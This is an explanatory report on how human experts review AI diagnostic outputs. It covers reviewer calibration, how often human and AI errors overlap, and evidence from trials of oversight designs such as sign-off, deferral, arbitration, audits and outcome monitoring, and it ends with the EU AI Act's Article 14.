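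A well-calibrated reviewer who knows the AI's accuracy would therefore defer to it when she is 80% sure of her own answer. An overconfident reviewer who says she is 95% sure when she is right 80% of the time would override the AI, and would be wrong in nearly four out of five of those cases. If the reviewer and the AI tend to fail on the same X-rays, she must be even surer for an override to be justified. If the AI is wrong only 1% of the time, she must be more than 99% sure, and people's confidence at that level is a poor guide to their accuracy, as it was for the volunteers in the forecasting tournament.

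Calibration helps a reviewer choose a sensible cut-off, but the number of errors she can remove depends on how well she tells the AI's wrong answers from its right ones, which d' can measure. The next table shows the share of the AI's errors she removes, after subtracting any errors she adds. It uses the bell-curve model behind d' and assumes she picks the best possible cut-off.

| Reviewer's d' for the AI's errors | 6.7% of AI answers wrong | 1% of AI answers wrong |
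|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 1% | About 0% |
| 2 | 23% | 5% |
| 3 | 61% | 37% |

The reviewer in the example has a d' of about 1.35 and currently adds 2.4 more errors than she removes. With the best cut-off, she would override the AI less often, catching 6 errors and adding 3.6. That net gain of 2.4 is the most she could achieve by changing her cut-off alone. A reviewer with a d' of about 0.8, like the physicians in Japan who judged an AI's lists of diagnoses, would gain little or nothing by overriding this AI.

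She could still improve her d', which the table holds constant, by getting new information, for example by comparing the X-ray with an older one or phoning the patient's doctor.

### Do people and AI systems fail on the same cases?

A person and a machine judge photographs of everyday things less similarly than two people do. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022), 145 people and five image-recognition programs sorted 4,800 distorted pictures into categories such as bear, boat and oven. The researchers estimated that underlying confidence in each label had a correlation of about 0.4 between a person and a program, and about 0.7 between two people.

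A statistical formula then merged the answers in pairs. Pairs of one person and one program often did better than two people or two programs, but only if the person and the program were about equally accurate. Even with a correlation of zero, a large enough gap in accuracy would have cancelled the advantage. People's confidence ratings also helped, raising accuracy on the most distorted pictures from 70.7% to 72.2% in one version of the formula.

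Medical cases offer more direct evidence. Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025), in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, compared 40,762 responses from physicians with those of five language models on 2,133 written cases. Physicians listed the correct diagnosis 51% of the time overall, but only 30% to 38% of the time on cases that a model had missed, depending on the model. So the errors overlapped, but a typical physician still knew the answer to about a third of the cases the AI missed.

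When a physician and a model were both wrong, they seldom gave the same wrong diagnosis. In a yes-or-no task, two wrong answers always agree, so nothing alerts the reviewer. With an open question, she may see that her diagnosis differs from the model's and order a test, even though both are wrong.

Merging one physician's list with one model's gave better results than either alone, even for models that were more accurate than most physicians. But the physicians never saw the models' answers; a formula combined the lists, giving more weight to sources that had done well on other cases. The result shows that physicians' judgments can improve a model's answers, but not whether physicians would make those improvements as reviewers.

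Those models are now old, and the errors that newer ones still make may be harder for doctors to catch. *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models* (Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues, 2026) tested eight physicians and five AI systems, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, on 150 invented consultations. Only one or two physicians saw each case, and overall they got the main diagnosis right 57% of the time. In eight cases, all five AI systems got it wrong, and in seven of those, every physician who saw the case was wrong too. If physicians' errors were unrelated to the AI systems' errors, that would be expected in only two or three of the eight.

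That comparison uses only cases that all five systems got wrong, which are the hardest ones, whereas a reviewer usually checks one system. When nobody agrees with the official answer to an invented case, that answer may be wrong. Several of the authors work for the company that makes one of the systems.

*Diagnostic Performance of Large Language Models for Orthopedic-Related Rare Diseases* reports a similar result for 40 rare bone and joint diseases. Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed four cases, and most of the senior physicians missed the same four. After seeing the model's answers, most seniors were right on 33 cases, up from 23, compared with 36 for the model alone. As a group, they corrected one of its errors but failed to adopt four of its right answers, so more errors remained after their review than the model had made.

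In *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026) want each hospital, before it adopts a language model, to measure how often its clinicians and the model are wrong on the same cases. To their knowledge, no hospital has published such a count. In their invented example of 1,000 cases, only the clinician is wrong in 80, only the model in 60, and both in 15. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong in about 7 cases, so the overlap is about twice what chance would produce. Even with this overlap, the clinician is right on 60 of the model's 75 errors, and a reviewer who holds to her view could catch most of them.

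Measuring the overlap precisely takes many cases. Amoei and colleagues suggest rejecting a model if shared errors exceed 1.2 times the number expected by chance, and requiring more data if the margin of error includes that limit. With the example's error rates, a reviewer and model whose errors were independent would pass only 3% of audits with 1,000 cases and 60% of audits with 20,000.

The overlap can also grow when the two work together, because a model that has seen the clinician's opinion is less independent than the same model working alone. Amoei and colleagues describe 58 sampled cases from the trial *From Tool to Teammate*, in which a language model answered either before or after the clinician. When it answered second, it repeated all of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of cases, but when it answered first, its list included all of them in only 3%.

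### Do pairs beat the better member?

The "fundamental theorem" of health informatics holds that a person and a computer together will outperform either alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?*, a 2026 article in BMJ Digital Health & AI, points out that recent results contradict this, because AI systems alone can outperform people with access to them on complex medical reasoning.

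The broadest evidence comes from *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In over 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. The effect sizes below are in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Average effect |
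|---|---|
| Pair against the person alone | +0.64 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 |
| Pair against the better of the two, when that is the person | +0.46 |
| Pair against the better of the two, when that is the AI | −0.54 |

Both sides of the argument about oversight can therefore cite real results. People usually do better with an AI's help, but when the AI is more accurate than the person, the two together usually do worse than the AI alone. The review *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that most of its 140 studies reported benefits for human–AI teams. This is compatible with the losses in the table, because a team can do better than a doctor alone and still do worse than the AI alone.

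Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments in which the AI was 73% accurate at each of two tasks, identifying birds and spotting fake hotel reviews. People identified birds with 81% accuracy on their own and 90% when working with the AI. They spotted fake reviews with 55% accuracy on their own and 69% with the AI, which is less than the AI achieved alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Skill probably also helps meet the net-benefit condition, because a skilled person can correct more of the AI's errors and is less likely to replace its right answers with wrong ones.

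The experiments cover many kinds of tasks and participants, and most predate the use of language models in medicine. But a 2026 meta-analysis of clinicians working with language models, which Amoei and colleagues cite, also found that the clinician and model together did not reliably beat the better of the two alone.

Trials by Goh and colleagues show how the result depends on the comparison. Goh, Gallo and colleagues' *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024) is the trial in which physicians with access to GPT-4 scored far below GPT-4 alone. Their small gain over physicians without it had a margin of error from a loss of 4 points to a gain of 8, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*

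In a second trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 physicians described how they would manage five patients. *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* reports that GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points and added about two minutes per case. Physicians using GPT-4 still did no better than GPT-4 alone.

In the third study, *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* (Goh, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), 50 physicians could revise their answers about a patient with chest pain after consulting GPT-4. Accuracy rose from 47% to 65% in one group and from 63% to 80% in the other. Much of the gain came from a triage question that only 12% had answered correctly at first. The trial shows that physicians will change their minds when the AI's answer is better. Because it used a single case,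 it provides little evidence about whether they would keep a correct answer when the AI is wrong.

Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, studied how people settle disagreements with an AI. Online workers answered multiple-choice questions, rated their confidence, saw an AI's answer and then answered again. GPT-4o alone got 88.4% of the questions right, but accuracy was only 85.1% when the workers made the final choice. When their first answer differed from GPT-4o's, the workers followed GPT-4o 70% of the time.

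The researchers then calculated the result of settling each disagreement with a rule based on the worker's stated confidence and the AI's record on that question. The rule followed GPT-4o 92% of the time and reached 87.7% accuracy. The workers had almost nothing to add to a much stronger AI, even when their confidence was used better. With a weaker model, Llama 3.1 8B, the workers did 1.4 points better than the rule, perhaps because they could read the model's answer and judge its reasoning. They were not experts, so a specialist's threshold for deferring to the AI should be higher.

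### Counting the same evidence twice

The best evidence on experts comes from *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), in which 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's probabilities. Five senior chest radiologists supplied the reference answers. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the participants, and the ideal combination of its probabilities with a radiologist's would have been more accurate than 86% of them. But seeing the AI's probabilities did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy.

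The reviewers did use the AI, and their estimates moved towards it. It helped when they were unsure, or when the AI was confident that a finding was absent. It hurt when they were already confident that nothing was wrong, or when the AI was uncertain, and these losses cancelled out the gains.

Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. The radiologists gave the AI's opinion too little weight, and they treated it as independent of their own. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found that people rely too much on their own first assessment when the AI is often more accurate. Giving good advice too little weight only reduces its benefit, but treating the AI's opinion as independent can make a decision worse than it would have been without the AI.

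Suppose a radiologist starts with even odds that an X-ray shows pneumonia, and a faint shadow raises her estimate to 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The AI also gives 80%. If its estimate is based on separate evidence, she should multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, or 94%. If its estimate is based on the same shadow, she should stay at 80%. If she treats the two opinions as independent when they aren't, she becomes too confident and is even less likely to notice an error she shares with the AI.

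In Kong and colleagues' mathematical model, someone who gives the AI full weight and ignores the overlap between its evidence and her own loses accuracy if she already has more than half of the AI's evidence and the AI is weak enough. Trusting the AI less reduces the loss. The usual advice to match trust to an AI's accuracy can therefore make people less accurate if they don't also allow for shared evidence.

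When Agarwal and colleagues corrected each radiologist's probabilities to match how often the disease was actually present, the pattern of gains and losses stayed the same, so better calibration would not have prevented the losses. Seeing the patient's history, which the AI never received, brought the radiologists' estimates about 4% closer to the reference answers. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go to either the radiologist or the AI alone, unless radiologists learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own information properly.

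People might learn to do this if they found out how their decisions turned out. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed the 74 papers behind Vaccaro and colleagues' results and found that most of the experiments gave participants no such feedback. Human–AI pairs did somewhat better in the experiments that gave it. When the AI explained its answers, pairs tended to outperform the better of the human or AI alone if people also got feedback, and to do worse than the better one if they didn't. The experiments differed in other ways too, so these comparisons can't show that feedback caused the improvement.

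How much a reviewer appears to help also depends on which outcome is measured. In *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025), experts used an AI to mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings. With its help, they typically identified individual awakenings no better than the AI alone. When they used the AI to check their own work, their total counts, which are what doctors use, were often more accurate than the AI's. Misses and false alarms can cancel out in a total, so a reviewer may make the total more accurate without reducing the number of individual errors.

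## Oversight designs and what each needs from the expert

The radiologist in the earlier example checked 900 AI answers and added more errors than she removed. The hospital could instead send her only the cases where the AI's confidence is low, ask for her reading before she sees the AI's, or have colleagues settle her disagreements with the AI. Each option changes which of her abilities the hospital depends on and which AI errors nobody will catch.

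### Sign-off on every output

In sign-off, as in the opening X-ray example, one expert accepts or changes every AI draft and has to notice the errors herself.

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, tested something close to this on mammograms from 220 women with known diagnoses. A first reader, either a radiologist or a commercial AI, drew boxes around suspicious areas. Four other radiologists then saw the boxes and could accept them, dismiss them or add their own. The table covers their 1,760 reviews, each of one breast.

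| First reading | Number | Changed by the second reader |
|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer | 52 | 20 (38%) |
| False alarm | 394 | 193 (49%) |
| Found a cancer | 316 | 13 (4%) |
| Correctly saw no cancer | 998 | 55 (6%) |

The second readers corrected 213 readings and spoiled 68, so their review helped. But a quarter of the first readings were wrong, which gave the second readers many errors to correct. If an AI were wrong in only 50 of 1,000 answers, a reviewer with the same overall rates (correcting 48% of errors and spoiling 5% of right answers) would correct 24 errors and introduce 49.

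The second readers were more sceptical of the AI than of their colleagues. After accounting for whether the first reading was correct, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the AI had gone first, mostly because the radiologists dismissed its false alarms. Telling them who had read first raised the share of cases in which they corrected an error from 13.6% to 19.1%, although the counts in the table imply about 12% overall, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Their scepticism didn't make up for the AI's extra false alarms, and final accuracy was lower when the AI went first (80.8%) than when a radiologist did (85.0%).

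A hospital can't judge how well sign-off works by how often reviewers change the drafts. In the *Blinded, randomized trial of sonographer versus AI cardiac function assessment*, cardiologists made fewer substantial changes to an AI's first assessments of heart function than to those of sonographers, the technicians who normally make them. The final results based on the AI's drafts also agreed better with cardiologists' earlier assessments of the same scans, which suggests that the AI's drafts were better. Without that comparison, fewer changes could equally have meant less careful checking.

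### Deferral by AI confidence

Under deferral, the AI decides some cases itself and passes the rest to a human expert. The expert judges these without seeing an AI answer, so she needs to be accurate on her own, especially on cases that are hard for the AI. She doesn't need to spot the AI's errors, because she never sees the cases it decides.

Suppose an AI reads 1,000 X-rays, gets 60 wrong and passes the 200 it is least confident about to a radiologist. If those 200 include 40 of the errors, the other 20 go into patients' records unchecked. If the AI's confidence is unrelated to its accuracy, the 200 include about 12 errors and about 48 go unchecked. A more skilled radiologist would not catch these errors either, because the radiologist never sees those X-rays. Deferral therefore relies on the AI being unsure when it is wrong, rather than on the expert noticing its errors.

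CoDoC is the best-known deferral system in medical imaging. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues describe it in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral* (2022; published in *Nature Medicine* in 2023). CoDoC learns from past cases for which it has the AI's confidence score, the clinicians' opinion and the true answer. For each level of the score, it estimates whether the AI or the clinicians are more likely to be right. A new case goes to the clinicians only if its score falls in a range where they do better. Even when the AI's confidence is low, the case therefore stays with the AI if the clinicians tend to do worse than the AI on similar cases.

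On mammograms from 25,856 British women, CoDoC passed some cases to the usual two readers, with a third opinion where necessary. This arrangement found as many cancers as the usual process alone, recalled 41 women per 1,000 for further tests instead of 48, and cut the number of human readings per woman from 2.1 to 0.7.

CoDoC also improved three of five commercial systems for spotting tuberculosis on chest X-rays, but not the two most accurate ones. To see whether any rule based on the AI's confidence could have improved those two, the researchers let CoDoC train on the test cases themselves and choose up to ten separate ranges of scores. Even with this unfair advantage, it gained almost nothing. The two systems were so much more accurate than the radiologists that passing cases to a radiologist would have helped at almost no level of confidence.

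These results come from old records of clinicians who read every case without knowing about any AI. The simulation assumes they would read a deferred case the same way. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption with 259 American clinicians, who chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. An AI estimated the chance of each of three causes. One group saw all the estimates, and the other saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. The table covers only the causes for which the AI's estimate was wrong or would have been withheld.

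| What the clinicians saw | Correct treatment decisions | Unneeded treatment given | Needed treatment missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Wrong estimates | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| A message that the AI defers | 55% | 41% | 42% |

Deferral removed the extra unneeded treatment but not the extra missed treatment. Some clinicians may have read deferral as "no disease", although they had confirmed beforehand that it meant the AI was giving no opinion, or the estimates they could see for the other conditions may have distracted them. Missed treatment rose by 2 points among clinicians who had used decision-support tools before and by 13 points among the rest. That comparison was exploratory, and the experienced users were also older and more likely to be physicians.

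The experiment also gave deferral an advantage it wouldn't have in a hospital. The researchers used the true diagnoses to decide what to withhold, so the AI never showed a wrong estimate to the deferral group. A real system can rely only on its own confidence. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites evidence that medical language models often commit to an answer even when allowed to abstain. Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, conclude from earlier studies that a model's ability to abstain well is almost unrelated to its accuracy, so a more accurate model may not make deferral safer.

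### How much can an AI decide alone?

*Adapt or Calibrate?* (Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi, 2026) measured how many AI answers about medical images a hospital could accept without review while keeping the error rate among them below a set limit. Five AI models with downloadable weights answered questions about the images. The researchers then looked for a confidence level above which they could be 95% sure that the error rate would stay under the limit on new questions of the same kind.

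With a limit of 20%, they could accept 37.6% of the answers about X-rays, CT and MRI scans. This required 1,000 questions with known answers, half to train a new confidence estimate and half to set the cut-off. The figure drops to 30.6% if the guarantee has to account for several questions sharing an image. For pathology slides, they could accept no answers without local training, and 11.4% after using 2,500 questions. With a limit of 5%, they could accept no answers.

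Those models were fairly weak, averaging 61% accuracy on the radiology questions and 40% on the pathology ones. The most successful model on radiology had 70% of its answers accepted, so today's strongest models might do considerably better. But a 20% error limit is far looser than most hospitals would want, and Khanmohammadi and colleagues offer it only as an illustration.

The study also shows that a hospital could easily use a local sample to set a cut-off that later allows more errors than it intended. When the researchers chose a cut-off that kept errors below 20% in one sample, the error rate on new questions exceeded 20% in 409 of 778 trials. With their stricter method, it did so in 1 of 210. The first method fails because it picks the cut-off that performed best on one sample, and part of that performance was luck.

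### Using the AI's score to decide how many people look

A hospital can use an AI's score to decide how many experts read each case, without letting the AI decide any case alone. The Swedish MASAI trial did this for breast screening, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, the AI scored each mammogram for cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could also see the AI's findings.

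*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for 105,934 women randomly assigned to this arrangement or to the usual two readers. The main measure was interval cancers, which are those diagnosed after a normal screening result and before the next screening is due.

There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. This is the 12% reduction in AusDoc's headline, but the margin of error runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. The trial shows that the AI arrangement was not much worse, as it was designed to test, but doesn't establish that there were fewer interval cancers. Screening with AI found a larger share of the cancers (80.5% compared with 73.8%), with no more false alarms. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer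 screening* puts the saving in reading work at 44%.

This is the strongest evidence for any of the designs, because it comes from a large randomised trial with real patients. But the trial tested the whole arrangement at once, so the gain may come from better use of the second radiologist, from the AI's marks on the images, or from both. It also does not show how often a radiologist found a cancer when the AI had given a low score. In those cases the radiologist was the only human safeguard, and the low score may have reassured her.

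### An independent reading first

In this design, the expert records her own answer before the software shows her the AI's. If the two differ, she knows at least one is wrong without having to study the draft. She still has to choose between them, and judging her own accuracy helps her do that. The comparison doesn't reveal mistakes she shares with the AI.

The evidence that this order gives better results is weak. In the trial *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first, 82% when they gave their own first and 75% without AI. The 3-point difference could be due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, those who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher, a difference less likely to be due to chance.

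The AI alone scored 87%, so clinicians who relied on its opinion were usually relying on a better answer than their own. With a less accurate AI, the result might be reversed. Average scores also can't show whether forming a view first protects people from the AI's mistakes, because the many cases the AI gets right would hide a small benefit on the few it gets wrong.

Other comparisons don't settle whether experts should have to make their own diagnosis before using the AI. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors became substantially more accurate whether they used the AI after making their own diagnosis or while making it. *Who Goes First?* (2022) tested both orders with 19 veterinary radiologists and suggests that AI may help most when it interrupts people's thinking as little as possible, which counts somewhat against requiring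 a diagnosis first.

The AI also has to form its view independently. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) reports that a clinician's opinion can make the AI's advice better or worse. The software should therefore lock both answers before showing either.

The main drawback is the time it takes, since the expert does all the work she would have done without AI. But the hospital gets a record of her initial decision, which it needs to measure what her review adds.

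### Two readers with arbitration

In arbitration, someone else chooses between two answers. In British breast screening, two people read each mammogram, and a further review settles their disagreements. At some centres, this review also covers every case that either reader wants to recall. Several research groups have tried replacing the second reader with AI.

The first reader only needs to read well independently. The arbitrators need to judge which of two answers is right, and they have an advantage over an ordinary reviewer because they know from the disagreement that something is wrong. But they never see the errors that both readers share, such as the 12 in the earlier example of 100 X-rays.

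*Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) tested arbitration with AI on past mammograms from 45,602 women. The study followed the women's records for 39 months, which included cancers that appeared after screening. Twenty-two readers, working in pairs, arbitrated the cases.

The final results with AI were about as good as with two human readers. Sensitivity was 49.2% compared with 48.0%, and specificity was 96.8% compared with 96.5%. Sensitivity looks low because the count includes cancers that doctors found only years later. The AI had seemed to offer much more before arbitration, when the first reader or the AI had flagged 32.4% of the interval cancers. After arbitration, only 8.8% of them were still marked for recall.

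The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women it had been right to recall. It would be unfair to blame them for every one. The researchers knew where the cancer was in 84 of these women. In 36 of those cases, the AI had marked the wrong place, and the arbitrators looked there, presumably saw nothing wrong and dismissed the recall. In another 24, the AI had marked only the cancer, and the arbitrators still dismissed the recall.

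The arbitrators were also doing the job the programme gave them. The published rates imply that arbitration in the AI group cancelled about 3,860 false recalls and about 117 true ones, a ratio of roughly 33 to 1. Whether that is a good trade-off depends on how much harm a late diagnosis does compared with an unnecessary recall.

A simulation that leaves out the arbitrators can therefore overstate the benefit of AI. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* calculated that using AI as the second reader would raise cancer detection before arbitration from about 8.7 to 10.2 per 1,000 women. Warren and colleagues' results suggest that arbitrators would lose much of that gain. In the same simulation, a human paired with the AI missed 40 cancers that two human readers had caught, 35 of them high risk.

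Arbitration also moves work from ordinary readers to arbitrators. In Warren and colleagues' study, first and second readings fell by about half, but arbitrations rose by 53%. Assuming one arbitration takes as long as five readings, total reading time still fell by 36% to 44%.

Arbitrators do better when they have information that the AI lacks. In *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, an AI picked out 1,345 mammograms for an extra human review. The reviewers recalled 55 women, 11 of whom had cancer. The reviewers dismissed more than half of the cases after looking at earlier mammograms, and most of these reviews took no longer than a routine reading.

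Whether two readings are independent depends on local practice. In an abstract in *Symposium Mammographicum Conference 2021*, based on surveys of British screening units, Lisa Hackney and colleagues found that reporting and arbitration varied between units. They recommend that second readers work without seeing the first reader's opinion, because this gives the best insight into how well each person reads.

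### Panels

In a panel, several experts judge the AI's answer together, and the result depends heavily on how they combine their views. Suppose each of three reviewers catches 40% of the AI's errors and wrongly overrides 5% of its correct answers, and their mistakes are independent.

| Rule for overriding the AI | Errors caught | Right answers overridden |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer decides | 40% | 5% |
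| At least two of three must agree | 35% | 0.7% |
| Any one of three is enough | 78% | 14% |

If the AI is wrong 5% of the time, the net-benefit condition requires a catch rate more than 19 times the false override rate. The ratio is 8 for one reviewer, about 5 for the "any one" rule, and nearly 50 for majority voting, even though majority voting catches fewer errors than one reviewer does. Real reviewers have similar training and miss similar things, so a real panel would gain less.

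Discussion could do better than voting, because one member can point to a nodule and the others can check it. But members need to know how confident to be. Aiyer and colleagues point out that groups tend to listen more to confident members, so overconfident members can lead the others astray, while underconfident members may be ignored or keep useful information to themselves. Being well calibrated about their own judgements therefore matters more for panel members than for a reviewer working alone.

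Aiyer and colleagues list group decisions among the underexplored topics in research on diagnostic confidence. The closest evidence on panels that check AI comes from Warren and colleagues' study, in which pairs of arbitrators made one joint decision per case. The study shows how well pairs performed, but not whether a pair did better than one arbitrator would have alone.

### Audits with known answers

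An audit tests the reviewer's accuracy instead of taking it on trust. The hospital mixes cases with known answers into her queue, including some that the AI got wrong, and counts how many of the AI's errors she catches and how many of its right answers she changes to wrong ones. Sossavi and colleagues' experiment was in effect a large audit of four radiologists.

The audit measures the reviewer's ability, so it works however good or bad she is. It is difficult because it requires many cases. To measure a catch rate of about 40% to within 10 points either way, an auditor needs about 92 AI errors. If the AI is wrong in 5% of its drafts, the auditor has to establish the right answer for about 1,840 ordinary drafts to find that many errors. If it is wrong in 1%, the number rises to about 9,200.

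Planting errors is much quicker, but the planted errors have to resemble the ones the AI makes. The best source would be its past mistakes, though a hospital only knows about the ones somebody found. Reviewers may also become more suspicious if they see errors more often than usual, and the audit would then overstate how many they normally catch. The hospital must also remove every planted error before it reaches a patient's record.

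Auditing an AI's confidence also takes many cases. With 250 questions or fewer, Khanmohammadi and colleagues could not guarantee a 20% error limit for their five models together on any of the image sets. A new scanner or a different mix of patients can invalidate the result, and the hospital then has to repeat the audit with new answers.

### Choosing reviewers by their track record

If some reviewers are much better than others, an organisation could give the best ones the hardest checks. Sinha and Pandey (2026), in *Knowing What You Know*, looked for such differences in 541,621 reviews by 483 bookkeepers, who checked how an AI had categorised financial transactions. The bookkeepers accepted the AI's answer 71% of the time. Sinha and Pandey counted a bookkeeper's change as right unless a different reviewer later overturned it.

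Researchers tracked each bookkeeper separately for each client and first looked at working style. Bookkeepers who decided quickly and consistently and rarely reversed themselves looked like experts, but they fell into two groups. In 1,211 pairings of a bookkeeper and a client, 99.2% of the changes stood. In another 577, only 5.2% did. This second group scored slightly higher for decisiveness, so a manager who promoted people for working quickly and never wavering would have favoured the unreliable group.

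The contrast is less dramatic than it sounds, partly because the grouping guaranteed some gap. Sinha and Pandey put a pairing in the reliable group if at least 85% of its changes stood and in the unreliable group otherwise, then reported how many changes stood in each group. The unreliable pairings also seem to have made very few changes. About 99% of all the bookkeepers' changes stood, which would be impossible if the unreliable group had made more than about 2% of them. With so few changes per pairing, one or two overturned changes could put a competent bookkeeper in the wrong group.

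Sinha and Pandey also found no improvement with time, and concluded that good reviewing is a stable trait rather than something people learn on the job. But the share of changes that stood was between 98.5% and 99.4% from the first week to beyond the sixteenth, which left almost no room to improve. They also measured time from a bookkeeper's first review for a particular client, so a bookkeeper with twenty years' experience would count as a beginner with each new client.

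More seriously, the measure counts a change as correct if it stands, but a change may stand because nobody looked at it again or because the next reviewer shared the mistake. The measure also ignores every AI error that a bookkeeper accepted, so someone who changes one obvious mistake a month and approves everything else would have a perfect record. The figures therefore measure whether people's overrides are right, and give almost no information about what share of the AI's errors they catch.

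Sinha and Pandey call the trait "metacognitive calibration", but the bookkeepers never said how confident they were. The study came closer to measuring how well they judged the AI's answers than how well they judged their own. Both authors are from a company, Docyt, and all the data come from one accounting platform.

The researchers also used these records to develop a better way to choose which transactions people should check. They trained a separate program to predict whether a bookkeeper would accept the AI's answer, based on the AI's confidence and facts such as how often people had accepted its answers for that vendor. They then simulated sending people the 20% of transactions where the program rated acceptance least likely. Bookkeepers had changed the AI's answer in 92.5% of these, so little of the checking would have been wasted.

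Even so, 29.1% of the answers that bookkeepers had changed would have gone through unchecked, compared with 36.3% when the researchers used the AI's own confidence. From the published figures, bookkeepers had changed about 1 in 10 of the entries that would have been accepted automatically. The program also learned from the bookkeepers' decisions, so it can't flag the kinds of error they habitually miss.

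### Monitoring outcomes across a service

The last design tracks patient outcomes. A screening programme can record how many women it recalls, how many have cancer and how many develop cancer after a normal result, and compare these figures before and after it introduces AI. The reviewer does not have to judge her own accuracy or the AI's. Tracking outcomes can also reveal errors that the AI and every human reader share, which none of the other designs can do without known answers.

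Some warning signs appear quickly. *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning* (Xi and Golden, 2026) describes a trial run of Google's mammography AI at 12 British screening sites, where it processed 9,266 cases without affecting anyone's care. The researchers tracked how many women the AI would have recalled. This showed them that current mammograms differed from the older ones they had used to set it up, and they adjusted its cut-off. But the recall rate measures only how many women the AI flags, so it could stay the same even if the AI flagged the wrong women.

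Missed cancers are a better measure, but they are few and take years to appear. At the rate in MASAI's control group, a hospital that screens 10,000 women would expect about 18 interval cancers, and chance alone could produce anything from 10 to 26. If a faulty AI raised the number by 30%, to about 23, the hospital couldn't tell the increase from chance. Even in MASAI, with about 53,000 women in each group, the difference between roughly 82 interval cancers and 93 could have been chance.

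Hospitals therefore have to pool their results, and the monitoring works best for harms that are common or show up soon. Missed cancers may also rise because the AI got worse, the readers stopped looking carefully or the patients changed. To identify the cause, the service needs the AI's answer and the human's first and final answers for each case.

The table sets out what each design requires of the people in it.

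| Design | Reading the case well alone | Judging one's own accuracy | Noticing the AI's errors | Choosing between two answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign-off on every output | Helps | Helps | Essential | Essential |
| Deferral by AI confidence | Essential for deferred cases | Not needed | Not needed, as nobody checks the rest | Not needed |
| Independent reading first | Essential | Helps when the answers differ | Disagreement reveals errors the expert doesn't share | Essential |
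| Two readers with arbitration | Essential for the first reader | Helps a little | Disagreement reveals errors the first reader doesn't share | Essential for the arbitrators |
| Panel | Helps | Essential if members discuss the case | One member may be enough in a discussion; a vote needs a majority | Essential |
| Audit with known answers | Not assumed | Not assumed | Measured | Measured |
| Choosing reviewers by track record | Not assumed | Not assumed | Hardly measured | Partly measured, through overrides |
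| Outcome monitoring | Not assumed | Not assumed | Not assumed | Not assumed |

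## What regulators ask of the reviewing expert, and the dispute over it

Laws and official guidance limit hospitals' choice of oversight design by describing what the reviewing expert should be able to do. The main texts on medical AI come from the European Union, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and the World Health Organization (WHO).

### The EU's Article 14

The EU AI Act's main rules on human oversight are in Article 14, which covers "high-risk" AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text. The maker of such a system must supply it in a way that enables the people overseeing it to:

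- understand its capacities and limits and monitor it, including for anomalies and unexpected performance
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or override its output
- stop it.

The article therefore relies on overseers to notice the AI's errors and choose well between its answer and their own, but it doesn't require anyone to measure whether they can. A maker might try to comply by providing a good manual, a warning about automation bias and an override button, even if most users still accepted most of the system's wrong answers. A regulator could object that Article 14 also requires that people can "effectively" oversee the system. But *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that it is still hard to define when oversight is effective, or when overseers recognise automation bias.

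Being aware of automation bias is also a much weaker requirement than resisting it. The physicians in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI still did worse with flawed AI recommendations than with sound ones.

Article 14 mentions the risk of trusting the AI too much but not the risk of wrongly overriding it. According to *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, the European Parliament's earlier draft would have required people not to interfere with a system if doing so would increase the risks or harm its performance. The final text leaves this out.

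The Act requires a second person only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, and not for medical diagnosis. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Because either of them can reject the match, this rule stops more false matches than a single reviewer would, but also rejects more true ones.

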